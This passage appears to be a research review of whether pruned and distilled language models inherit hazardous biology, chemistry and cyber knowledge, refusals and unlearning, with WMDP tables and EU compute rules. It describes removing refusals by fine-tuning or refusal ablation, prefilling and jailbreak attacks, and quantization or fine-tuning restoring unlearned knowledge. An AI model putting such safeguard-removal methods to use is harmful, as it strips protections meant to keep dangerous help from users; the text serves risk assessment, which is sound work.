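They removed the refusals in two ways. One was a short fine-tuning run, on either 51 harmful requests with helpful answers or a set of harmless conversations. The other, refusal ablation, finds the pattern of activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it, with no training at all. These are the results, in percent:

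| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Complies with harmful biology requests, as released | Complies after refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 | 40 | 36 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 | 46 | 40 | 3 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 53 | 46 | 0 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 | 67 | 56 | 39 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 73 | 62 | 3 | not available |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51 | 37 | 34 | 74 | not available |
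| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67 | 44 | 41 | 75 | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75 | 50 | 53 | 43 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81 | 61 | 61 | 20 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84 | 64 | 63 | 21 | 98 |

Refusal ablation made models much more compliant but moved no model's WMDP score by more than two points. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing nearly every biology request to answering 98% of them, while its biology score went from 73 to 74. Fine-tuning lowered scores further in a few cases. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B lost nine points on the cyber part after training on 1,000 harmless examples.

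Developers give derived models different post-training from their parents, which can change how often they refuse. A test of general facts in ordinary conversation can make a cautious model look ignorant. WMDP scores computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the four answer letters mostly avoid this problem, so they are a reasonable way to compare models that refuse to different degrees.

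Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the WMDP score by the compliance rate to estimate how much a model could help with harmful requests. After refusal ablation, the biology estimates are 0.38 for the 1B model, 0.73 for the 8B and 0.82 for Llama 3.1 70B. As released, all the Llama models in the table except the 70B score below 0.05 because they refuse, while the Qwen models comply more often and score from about 0.16 to 0.50. The product overstates how much the smallest models could help, since a model that knew nothing and always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing. Correcting for guesses would widen the gap between small and large models.

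Llama's biology score rises by 28 points between the smallest and largest models. The 1B model actually has 1.2 billion parameters, so the increase in size is about 340-fold, or 2.53 tenfold steps, and the average slope is about 11 points per tenfold. That average hides a big change along the way:

| Step | Gain in biology score per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| 1B to 3B | 21 points |
| 3B to 8B | 18 points |
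| 8B to 70B | 11 points |
| 70B to 405B | 3 points |

A flattening curve is expected when a test's questions are broadly similar in difficulty. On Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes, accuracy at any one level of obscurity rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as models grow. The overall score follows a straight line because it averages seven levels whose curves rise at different sizes. WMDP has no such levels, so a straight line fits its scores only roughly, and the slope depends heavily on which sizes are included.

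### The two Llama models that can't be in the baseline

Another problem with the average slope of 11 is that the 1B and 3B models are themselves derived from Llama 3.1 8B, so a baseline that includes them would already contain any effect of derivation. They can instead serve as test cases against a baseline of the other three Llama models, which were all trained from scratch.

The Llama line then rests on three models, none smaller than 8B. Qwen 2.5 gives a second baseline, because nothing suggests that Alibaba pruned any of its five sizes and they extend below 1B. Fitting a line to each family's biology scores gives these expectations for the 3B model, which has 3.2 billion parameters:

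```
Llama 3.1 line:  67.5 +  7.2 x log10(3.2)  =  71.1     excess = 66 - 71.1 = -5.1
Qwen 2.5 line:   59.9 + 14.1 x log10(3.2)  =  67.0     excess = 66 - 67.0 = -1.0
```

The same calculation for both models and all three parts of WMDP, in whole points, gives:

| Model and baseline | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B against Llama 3.1 | −5 | −3 | −3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B against Qwen 2.5 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
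| Llama 3.2 1B against Llama 3.1 | −11 | −4 | −3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B against Qwen 2.5 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Parent, Llama 3.1 8B, against Qwen 2.5 | 0 | +1 | −6 |

All twelve figures for the derived models are negative, but most are small compared with the errors involved, so they do not establish that derivation makes a model know less than its size predicts. Qwen's own 1.5B model is about five points above the Qwen biology line, and its 0.5B model is about five points below it. The Llama line is worse for this purpose because it extends a flattening curve down to sizes where the real curve is steeper. It therefore overestimates small models' scores, and the −11 is certainly exaggerated.

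The cyber column shows how much the training text matters. The 3B model scores six points below Qwen, but so does its parent, and Llama 3.1 70B scores seven points below the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B. Alibaba may have used more code or security material than Meta did. In this column, the pruned models have inherited their family's weakness, and pruning may not have lowered their scores.

A direct comparison leads to a similar conclusion. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 67 on biology, one point more than the pruned Llama 3.2 3B, with less than half the parameters. Someone who wanted the most biology knowledge in a phone-sized model would have had no reason to choose the pruned one.

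The 3B model has 40% of its 8B parent's parameters but keeps 85% of the parent's WMDP biology score, 75% of its chemistry score and 71% of its cyber score, counting only the points above guessing. On the Incompressible Knowledge Probes, the same model lost almost three-quarters of the rarer facts that its parent knew. Part of the difference is that choosing one of four answers is easier than producing an answer unaided. Much of what WMDP covers is also fairly well documented. Li and colleagues based biology questions on published research papers and describe some of the material as easy to find online.

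### Derived models that nobody has tested

Neither NVIDIA nor Mistral appears to have published WMDP scores for Minitron, Nemotron Nano 2 or Ministral 3, and Dombrowski and colleagues did not test any of them. Their MMLU scores allow a rough guess, because models that do well on MMLU tend to do well on WMDP. Zephyr 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Yi 34B all scored between three and eight points higher on WMDP's biology part than on MMLU. Adding that range to a derived model's MMLU score gives a projected biology score:

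| Derived model | MMLU | Projected WMDP biology score | Qwen 2.5 line at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B | 63.8 | 67 to 72 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B (width) | 60.5 | 64 to 69 | 69 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 76.1 | 79 to 84 | 73 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70.7 | 74 to 79 | 67 |

If this guess is right, NVIDIA's two models would show no excess and Mistral's would be at least six points above the line. But Mistral's models are more than a year newer than Qwen 2.5, and MMLU scores at a fixed size have been rising by about seven points a year. A baseline of models from the same period would probably remove most of the apparent excess. Three models are also too few to establish a reliable link between the two tests. Ministral 3 is still probably the best family to test first for a real excess, since it has the strongest general scores for its size of any derived family with published results.

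### What else could raise or lower a score

A derived model could score higher on WMDP than its size predicts for reasons unrelated to hazardous facts. The simplest is that it may be newer than the models it is compared with. Developers keep finding better ways to choose and clean training text, so a model derived in 2026 should be compared with models trained from scratch in about 2026.

Developers also train on different mixes of subjects. Two from-scratch models of the same size can score several points apart because one developer used more scientific papers. A baseline should therefore include many model families, so that these differences average out instead of one developer's choices affecting every comparison. Ideally, a derived model would be compared with a from-scratch model trained by the same developer on the same text.

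Leaked questions could also raise a derived model's score. WMDP has been public since 2024, so web text collected since then may include its questions. Retraining often uses newer text than the parent's original training did, so a derived model might answer some questions correctly because it saw them during retraining. This would look the same as an excess of hazardous knowledge.

Finally, a small model can fail a multiple-choice test because it handles the format badly. A pruned model can inherit its parent's ability to match a question to a lettered option, while a from-scratch model with little training may not yet have learned it. In NVIDIA's tests at equal compute, 4B models trained from random weights stayed near 25% on MMLU, which may partly reflect trouble with the format. A researcher could check by also measuring how far a derived model's MMLU score exceeds what its size predicts.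 An excess of five points on both WMDP and MMLU would probably come from general ability, while five points on WMDP and none on MMLU would suggest hazardous knowledge in particular.

### Storage limits or inheritance

One expectation is that a derived model knows no more than any other model of its size, because small models lack room for rare facts. On this view, pruning a 24B model to 3B forces out most of what the larger model knew, and rare technical facts go first. The opposite expectation is that a derived model keeps more than its size suggests. Its parameters come from a larger model that learned those facts, and the teacher's probabilities keep reminding it of them during retraining. The two views predict different results:

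| Observation | If storage limits decide | If inheritance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Score against fully trained models of the same size | About equal | Higher |
| Two students of equal size, cut from parents of different sizes | About equal | Higher for the one with the more knowledgeable parent |
| Rare technical facts that the parent knew | Mostly lost | Often kept |
| Longer retraining on general text | Little effect on the excess | The excess shrinks as other text overwrites old facts |

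The case that a model's size limits how much it can store is strongest for general facts. Four pruned models in Li's sample scored at or below what their size predicts, and the Llama 3.2 results on WMDP are consistent with that. But the limit may apply less to hazardous knowledge, which takes up very little space.

A 3B model has ample room for everything that WMDP covers. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store about 6 billion bits. Picking one of four answers takes 2 bits, so the answers to all 4,157 WMDP questions come to about 8,300 bits. Even if the model needed 100 bits of background for each question, the total would be about 416,000 bits, less than 0.01% of its capacity.

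The limit therefore makes facts compete, because training adjusts parameters to predict text better on average, and facts that appear often take priority over facts that appear rarely. Li found that, for 78 general-knowledge questions about entities with English Wikipedia pages, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of models that knew the answer. Models recognised the most prominent entities by name 73% of the time but knew their founding years only 47% of the time, presumably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't give the year it opened.

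By the same logic, a small model is likely to know a notorious pathogen's name and the outline of its history, but less likely to know specialist details that only a few papers record. A derived model retrained on general text would follow the same pattern. But a small model has room for such details, so retraining it on text concentrated on one specialist subject could give a quite different result. The scores of general-purpose derived models therefore don't set an upper limit on what a small model could know about a single field.

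The best evidence for inheritance comes from short training runs, where a derived model does far better than one trained from scratch. To assess hazard, however, a derived model should be compared with small models that developers have trained on trillions of tokens. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, most of the pruned model's advantage in predicting text had disappeared after 500 billion tokens. Some advantage remained, so inheritance may have a lasting effect, but it is unclear whether that includes any technical knowledge because the loss was averaged over all text.

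Both explanations could be partly right. The derived model may inherit moderately rare technical facts that a small model trained from scratch would learn slowly, while neither model would know the rarest facts. The derived model would then score slightly higher than its size predicts on a test like WMDP, but not on a test of very obscure facts.

### Inherited or relearned

A derived model can know a hazardous fact because the fact survived pruning or because the model relearned it from the retraining text. Filtering the retraining text would prevent relearning, but it would not remove facts that survived pruning.

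The length of the retraining run gives some idea of which is more likely. Suppose a technical fact appears once in every 100 billion tokens of text:

| Model | Training tokens | Times the model meets the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from scratch | 15 trillion | 150 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, retraining | 94 billion | about 1 |
| Ministral 3, retraining | 1 to 3 trillion | 10 to 30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, retraining | up to 9 trillion | up to 90 |

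A model is unlikely to learn a fact that appears only once in its training data, so if Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B knows such a fact, it probably inherited it from the larger model. The two Llama 3.2 models are a poor test of inheritance because they were retrained for so long that they had nearly as much chance to learn the fact as a from-scratch model would. They may be closer to from-scratch models with a good starting point. Although they don't know more hazardous material than their size predicts, models with short retraining runs still might.

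The teacher's probabilities can pass on facts that the retraining text leads up to but doesn't state, but they convey little about subjects the text never touches.

A fairly small experiment could separate these routes. A researcher would remove documents about hazardous subjects from a body of training text, then train four models of the same shape on what remained:

| Starting parameters | Training | What a WMDP score above the first row would indicate |
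|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary next-token loss | This is the baseline |
| Random | Distillation | Knowledge passed on by the teacher's probabilities |
| Cut from the parent | Ordinary next-token loss | Knowledge that survived in the weights |
| Cut from the parent | Distillation | Both together |

Repeating the four runs with the documents left in would show how much the models relearn. A version of the test without the teacher might need no new training. Xu and colleagues have already trained matching pairs of 4.5B models, with one model in each pair starting from random weights and the other from a pruned Llama 3.1 8B. If they kept those models, they could run WMDP on them in hours. The result would be better evidence on this question than anything now public, although a developer's fully trained small models would still be a more relevant baseline for judging risk.

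### Cyber knowledge in professional exams

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) also tested cyber knowledge across many model sizes, giving dozens of models practice questions for professional certificates in computer networking and security. The researchers took the questions from public exam-preparation websites and checked them by hand. A model got credit for a question only if it chose every correct option and no wrong ones.

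These questions are for people who defend and maintain systems, so a high score does not show knowledge of attacks. The test is still useful here because it includes Llama 3.2 3B, its parent and several models of similar size. The table gives the average over four sets of questions, on Cisco networking, Fortinet security products, industrial control systems, and an international standard for securing them:

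| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.3 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B (derived)** | **51.7** |
| Ministral 3B | 54.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (parent) | 54.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 61.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.6 |

As in Li's sample, the two small Ministral models are probably the 2024 releases and not the pruned ones.

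Llama 3.2 3B, the derived model, scores between the two other models of roughly its size, so it shows no clear excess of hazardous knowledge. It is only 2.3 points behind its parent, but the four sets contain 437 questions in total, so the margin of error is about five points. On the 43 questions about industrial control systems, it beat its parent by 74.4 to 65.1, a difference of four questions. Ministral 3B likewise has a higher average than Ministral 8B.

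Keppler and colleagues found a strong link between size and score over the whole range, but models of the same size differed widely. Newer models often scored much higher than older ones of the same size. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 68.4, compared with 53.8 for Llama 2 70B. Mistral Small 3.1, the parent of the Ministral 3 family, slightly outscored a Llama model with about 17 times as many parameters. Comparing Ministral 3 models with an older small model could therefore make pruning look far more effective than it is.

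Size also helped much less with some subjects than with others. On the hardest third of the questions about the industrial standard, scores barely rose with size, and even the largest models stayed below 40%. Keppler and colleagues suggest this is because web text contains little about formal standards and the details of particular products. A smaller model cannot inherit material that its parent never learned, and the same limit applies to hazardous knowledge that is missing from public text.

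### Excess and absolute hazard

A derived model with no excess can still be a concern. According to the Qwen line, a 14B model trained from scratch would score about 76 on WMDP's biology part, and a derived 14B model with no excess would score the same. Allowing for guesses, either would know the answers to about 68% of the questions, compared with 77% for Llama 3.1 70B. At four bits per parameter, the weights of a 14B model take up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

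Two comparisons are relevant to someone assessing a large model before release. The first is the excess, which shows whether derivation concentrates knowledge in a small model. The second is between a likely derived model and the best small model already available to download. The two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a derived 3B model scored 71 on biology, four points above the Qwen line. If another available 3B model already scored 74, releasing the parent would add little in that respect. If the best available one scored 66, the derived model would set a new high for its size.

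The absolute level also depends on how well a model can use what it knows, which multiple-choice questions measure poorly. Helping with a real attack would involve planning many steps, noticing mistakes and adapting advice to a particular situation. Dombrowski and colleagues say they know of no public test that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and that publishing one could be a security risk. They multiply knowledge by compliance as a substitute, and warn that this may overstate a model's danger if it handles harmful requests less well than the harmless WMDP questions.

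Small models seem to be less useful in practice than their WMDP scores suggest. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models to comply with harmful requests, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions fell by 22 points for the 1B model but only 5 for the 405B. But refusal ablation caused almost no loss at any size, so someone misusing a model could avoid most of the loss that way.

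Retraining can also add skills that make the same knowledge more useful, as it did for mathematics in the 3B Ministral reasoning model. A derived model with an ordinary amount of hazardous knowledge but an unusual ability to reason could have a harmless-looking WMDP score and still give better help on a long technical problem than older models with the same score.

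## Do the parent's refusals, or knowledge removed from it, carry over?

A derived model can inherit refusals only if its parent was trained to refuse before pruning, and retraining probably weakens any it inherits. Many derived models are made from base models, so any refusals come from their own developers' post-training. It is less clear whether knowledge removed from a parent stays out of models derived from it, because nobody seems to have removed hazardous knowledge from a large model, pruned and distilled it, and then tested the result.

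### Cutting a base model

A base model refuses little, and neither pruning nor retraining on general text gives it many examples of someone declining a request.

Some base models pick up a little caution from their training text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by prefilling, which means supplying the opening words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B still refused or gave a warning 19% and 48% of the time, respectively. These figures probably overstate how often the models refused, because they come from a keyword search that also catches passing remarks that something is illegal. A derived model might inherit this caution, but it is too weak to count as a safeguard.

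NVIDIA and Mistral both post-trained their derived models, mainly to make them useful. NVIDIA tested its models on following instructions, holding a conversation, answering from documents and calling software functions. Both companies also used preference training, which can teach refusals if human or model raters score them higher. Neither the Minitron paper nor *Ministral 3* appears to report how often the finished models refuse harmful requests.

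Mistral's use of post-trained teachers is another way refusals could carry over. A student trained to match the probabilities of a teacher that refuses could learn to refuse too, but only where the retraining text contains requests that call for a refusal, and general web text rarely does.

Post-training can make a derived model refuse almost as reliably as its parent. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta's post-training did this for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B.

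### Compressing a model that already refuses

Early research on the safety of compressed models looked mostly at offensive text and bias. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compressed the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and of Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They tried four sparse pruning methods, removing between 10% and 60% of the parameters, and three quantization methods, and did not retrain the models afterwards.

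More heavily pruned models wrote less toxic text, apparently because they were losing the ability to write at all. Under the crudest method, toxicity fell almost to zero when the output was no longer readable English. The classifiers that scored the text could not distinguish harmless writing from gibberish.

In a second kind of test, the models had to choose between groups of people, for example by guessing from an ambiguous story who had done something wrong. Bias stayed the same or grew as pruning increased. Instruction training had brought toxic writing close to zero in the uncompressed models, but it did not reduce this bias. The uncompressed Llama 2 13B scored 7.2 on one measure of bias, and its instruction-trained Tülu version scored 8.4. The models also kept their existing bias between dialects after compression. Moderate quantization had little effect on any of these measures.

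*Beyond Perplexity* is now mainly useful as a warning about method, because it covers 2023 models and does not test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A safety test on a damaged model should also check that the model still writes sensible answers.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested refusals in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B compressed in several ways, including models made by pruning and distillation. Each version took three safety tests. The misuse test has several hundred malicious requests that a model should refuse. The jailbreak test has 1,300 prompts designed to trick a model into complying. The third test has 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a model loses points for refusing them.

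| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Misuse | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests | Overall, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 100 |
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 87.1 | 77.9 | 59.5 | 98.0 |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 88.7 | 37.0 | 62.0 | 84.4 |
| Half the parameters set to zero (Wanda) | 77.9 | 91.0 | 61.5 | 100.7 |
| Two in every four parameters set to zero (Wanda) | 59.5 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 95.7 |
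| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, depth-pruned | 36.0 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, width-pruned | 35.6 | 87.9 | 63.0 | 84.2 |

Llama-3.1-Minitron refused only about 36% of the malicious requests, but its overall scores of 84 and 86 look fairly good. The overall score is the average of three ratios, each comparing the pruned model's score with the original's. For the depth-pruned model, these are 41% on misuse, 101% on jailbreaks and 117% on harmless requests, which average 86%. A model that rarely refuses anything scores higher on harmless requests, which partly hides its failure to refuse malicious ones.

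The most likely reason for the low misuse score is that the Minitron models had no refusal training. NVIDIA made them from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and von Rad and colleagues describe them only as the open-source pruned variants. If those were base models, they never had the original chat model's refusals. Their instruction-following scores of 14.0 and 12.7, compared with 28.3 for the original, fit this explanation.

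General damage from pruning is a weaker explanation. The more restrictive Wanda version, pruned from a model that had learned to refuse, followed instructions just as badly (scoring 12.3) but still refused 60% of the malicious requests.

Low-Rank Clone, another distilled model in the Qwen results, was made by combining a gentler kind of pruning with distillation from Qwen 2.5 7B, using about 20 billion tokens. It refused 81.2% of malicious requests, compared with 91.0% for the original, and followed instructions almost as well. The comparison doesn't show whether it inherited its refusals or learned them in later training.

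The jailbreak results are much less reliable. Three of the eight compressed Qwen models have the same score, 35.00, and the uncompressed Llama and Qwen models both score 86.97. Such repeats are unlikely on a test with 1,300 prompts. The automatic judge also agreed with a human on only 8 of the 13 jailbreak answers that von Rad and colleagues checked, compared with all 13 misuse answers. The large drop for GPTQ in particular needs confirming.

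Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, general ability and safety were essentially uncorrelated (−0.04), so a developer can't infer from a good MMLU score that a compressed model still refuses malicious requests. Quantization barely changed how often either model refused plain malicious requests, so the risk of losing refusals seems greater for methods that remove parameters.

### Retraining a post-trained parent

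NVIDIA has cut several models, including Llama-Nemotron Super and Ultra, from parents that were already post-trained. Such a model starts with some or all of its parent's refusals, but it is then trained further, which may erode them even when the training text is harmless.

Orgad and colleagues measured this erosion on unpruned models. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full and specific help). Then they trained each model for one pass through Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

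| Model | Before harmless training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Retraining after pruning takes far longer than one pass through Dolly, so it could weaken refusals more. Distillation might limit the loss if the teacher is the post-trained parent and the text includes harmful requests, because the student then relearns the parent's refusals. Without such requests, the student gets no further training in refusing. It is sensible to repeat refusal training at the end and test the finished model, regardless of how its parent performed.

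### Choosing what the cut and the retraining preserve

A developer worried about hazardous knowledge might try to keep it out of the smaller model by choosing which text samples are used to compute the importance scores. If none of the samples are about virology, neurons that respond mainly to virology will get low scores and be pruned.

The choice of sample text affects which abilities a pruned model keeps. Von Rad and colleagues removed half the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT, a sparse pruning method that uses sample text. On school arithmetic, the pruned model scored 36.9 with ordinary web text as the sample and 55.0 with mathematics and science problems, compared with 76.8 for the original model. Its MMLU score was 48.3 with web text and 56.9 with the problems. Some of the arithmetic gain may reflect familiarity with the format, since the problems came partly from the training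 questions for the same test.

That result is about preserving a skill. Removing a body of facts is harder because the same neuron may help with virology, vaccines and the spelling of Latin names, so deleting it would weaken all three. Retraining could then restore the hazardous knowledge along with the rest, because the teacher model still contains it.

Filtering the retraining text looks more practical, although it can't remove facts that survived pruning. Retraining usually takes far less text than the parent's training did, so a developer could filter that text much more carefully. A run as long as Mistral's would take more work to filter, but filtering would also matter more because the model would have more chances to relearn what was removed.

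Only the developer who prunes a released model controls how it is pruned and retrained. If Meta removed hazardous knowledge from a model before releasing it, someone else could still prune the model and retrain it on unfiltered text.

### Harmful answers and facts

A more precise cut might target the parameters that matter most for harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues developed a method for this that removes individual parameters, chosen by their effect on two sets of text. One set has 412 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other has 412 ordinary instructions with good answers. For each parameter, the program estimates how much worse the model would predict the harmful answers without it:

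```
score = parameter x slope of the loss with respect to that parameter
```

The slope is how fast the loss changes as the parameter changes. A strongly negative score means setting the parameter to zero would make the harmful answer less likely. The program sets the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except any that are also important for the ordinary instructions.

The method removes about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8B model. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it cut the harmfulness score by 82% and lowered trivia accuracy by no more than five percentage points, even after Orgad and colleagues had disabled the model's refusals and prefilled its answers. Removing parameters found using one kind of harm, such as writing malware, also reduced harmful answers of other kinds. Removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar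 sizes had almost no effect.

They then tried the same method on facts, looking for the parameters that mattered most for answering 1,000 trivia questions. Removing those parameters lowered trivia scores and harmful answers roughly in proportion. The method could separate the ability to give harmful answers from general ability, but it couldn't isolate factual recall in the same way. This was one control experiment, and another method might do better.

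The knowledge behind the harmful answers also mostly stayed in the model. The edited models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers. After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, they largely regained the ability to answer, although some answers had the right form but little useful content. If a developer applied this method to a parent before pruning it, the parent would therefore still contain most of the hazardous facts, and a smaller model could inherit them.

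The method's effect also depends on when the developer applies it. Tested against prefilling attacks alone, and with the same limit on lost trivia accuracy, it cut harmful answers by 92% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 48% in the base version. Minitron and Ministral 3 both came from base parents. In the Qwen 2.5 base models, the cut was about 93%, perhaps because they had already learned some caution. Orgad and colleagues believe that alignment training, the post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour, concentrates the ability to answer harmful requests in fewer parameters.

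The method works worst at the sizes where most people would want a derived model. In the Qwen 2.5 chat family, it failed to separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5B and had a large drawback at 7B, while the 14B and 32B models gave the best results. Even where it worked, it had side effects, such as raising Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmless personal finance questions from 2% to 70%.

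### Unlearning and quantization

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Developers often test the result at full precision, but people usually run small models quantized, and quantization can bring back some of the removed knowledge.

Quantizing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning removed, because it rounds each parameter to one of a limited set of values. If the closest of these values are about 0.00084 apart and unlearning moves a parameter by 0.000002, the parameter will usually round to the same value as it would have without the change. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) calculate in *Forgetting That Sticks* that unlearning makes changes of about 0.000002 when it is spread over all the parameters of an 8B model and has to protect the model's other abilities. They cite earlier work in which 4-bit quantization recovered up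 to 83% of the removed knowledge.

They tested six existing methods and their own, MANSU, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 8B, using WMDP as the knowledge to remove. MANSU changes only the parts of the network that seem most responsible for the unwanted answers, and makes each change large enough to survive rounding. Some of the results for Llama on the biology questions, in percent, were:

| Method | WMDP biology, full precision | After 4-bit quantization | MMLU |
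|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.3 | not given | 60.3 |
| Push the model away from the answers, all layers | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| The same, three layers only | 54.7 | 57.3 | 48.3 |
| Train the model to prefer other answers (NPO) | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

Pushing the model away from the answers in every layer seemed to remove the targeted knowledge, but it also wrecked the model's general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell below the 25% that guessing would give, which is a bigger problem than the five points that quantization restored.

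Quantization had a smaller effect than Sadhu and colleagues describe. They write that every method of the first type regained six or seven points on this test, but their table gives gains of 5.0 and 2.7. Scores rose after quantization in 21 of the 36 combinations of the six existing methods, two models and three parts of WMDP, but by five points or more in only four. The largest gain was from 27.0 to 40.3, for one method's cyber score on Qwen 3 8B. Sadhu and colleagues are also promoting their own method, which left the Llama model 18 points above guessing on biology.

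None of these experiments involved structured pruning or distillation. Pruning keeps the surviving parameters at their exact values, so it wouldn't round away the small changes made by unlearning, as quantization does. Retraining is the larger risk, since billions of tokens of general text could move the parameters much further than unlearning did, in either direction. Developers may then quantize the derived model, as NVIDIA did with its 4B Nemotron 3 Nano. Those who rely on unlearning should therefore measure hazardous knowledge again after the final quantization.

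### Distilling from a teacher that has unlearned

Distillation may make unlearning last longer, depending on where the student's parameters come from. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model that had an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. Its answers changed as intended, but a little fine-tuning soon brought the ability back. When they instead trained a randomly initialised student on the outputs of an unlearned model, the student copied that model's behaviour and was much harder to retrain in the unwanted ability.

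A student that starts from random parameters learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it can't pick up knowledge that the teacher holds but no longer shows. Training such a student takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried distilling the unlearned model into a copy of itself that they had partly scrambled with random noise. More noise made the result more robust but took more computing. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting produced a model as robust as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The approach also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

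A pruned student falls between a full copy of its parent and a randomly initialized model. It has lost many of the parent's parameters, but the ones that remain are exact copies and may hold knowledge that unlearning only hid. Starting with what the parent learned reduces the training the student needs, but it is a disadvantage when some of that knowledge was meant to be removed. The more parameters a developer scrambles or removes, the less hidden knowledge can survive, but the more retraining the student needs.

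A developer could test this by unlearning a subject in a parent, pruning the parent, and distilling the pruned model on filtered text with the unlearned parent as the teacher. They could then measure how much fine-tuning on the subject it takes to restore the pruned student's WMDP score, and compare that with a student of the same shape that started from random parameters. If the pruned student recovered much faster, it must have kept knowledge that its score before fine-tuning didn't reflect.

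## Who must assess a derived model, and can its origin be traced?

In most cases, nobody has a legal duty to assess a model that an outsider makes by pruning released weights. Lawmakers in the European Union, New York and California base duties mainly on how much computing a developer used for training, and deriving a model takes little. Anyone tracing a derived model has to rely mostly on its maker's account, because there is little published evidence on how well detection methods work on pruned language models.

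### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

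The Commission chose 10²³ because that much computing is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Most derived models have more parameters than that and still fall below the line:

| Derived model | Operations used to derive it | Share of 10²³ | Share of the parent's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | 0.08 × 10²² | 0.8% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B | 0.9 × 10²² | 9% | 1% |
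| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 3.6 × 10²² | 36% | 5%, if the parent trained on 10 trillion tokens |

Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B scored higher on MMLU than Llama 3.1 8B, which took about 20 times as much computing. The Commission still counts a model below the computing threshold as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, as Minitron presumably can. But a developer who checks only the threshold would conclude that the rules don't apply.

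### The one-third rule for modifiers

Under a separate European Commission test, people who modify someone else's model become the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances.

NVIDIA's 8B model shows how the rule works when the parent's compute is unpublished, as it appears to be for Mistral NeMo. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the figure uses a third of 10²³ instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the parent has systemic risk:

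```
fallback threshold                            3.3 x 10^22

training the student                          1.9 x 10^22
  + running the teacher                       2.9 x 10^22
  + teacher correction                        3.6 x 10^22
```

The model exceeds the fallback threshold only if all the teacher's compute counts, and NVIDIA could probably avoid the fallback by estimating the parent's training compute. For 3.6 × 10²² FLOP to be a third of that, Mistral would have had to train its 12B model on only about 1.5 trillion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion at around the same time. NVIDIA therefore almost certainly stayed well below the one-third threshold.

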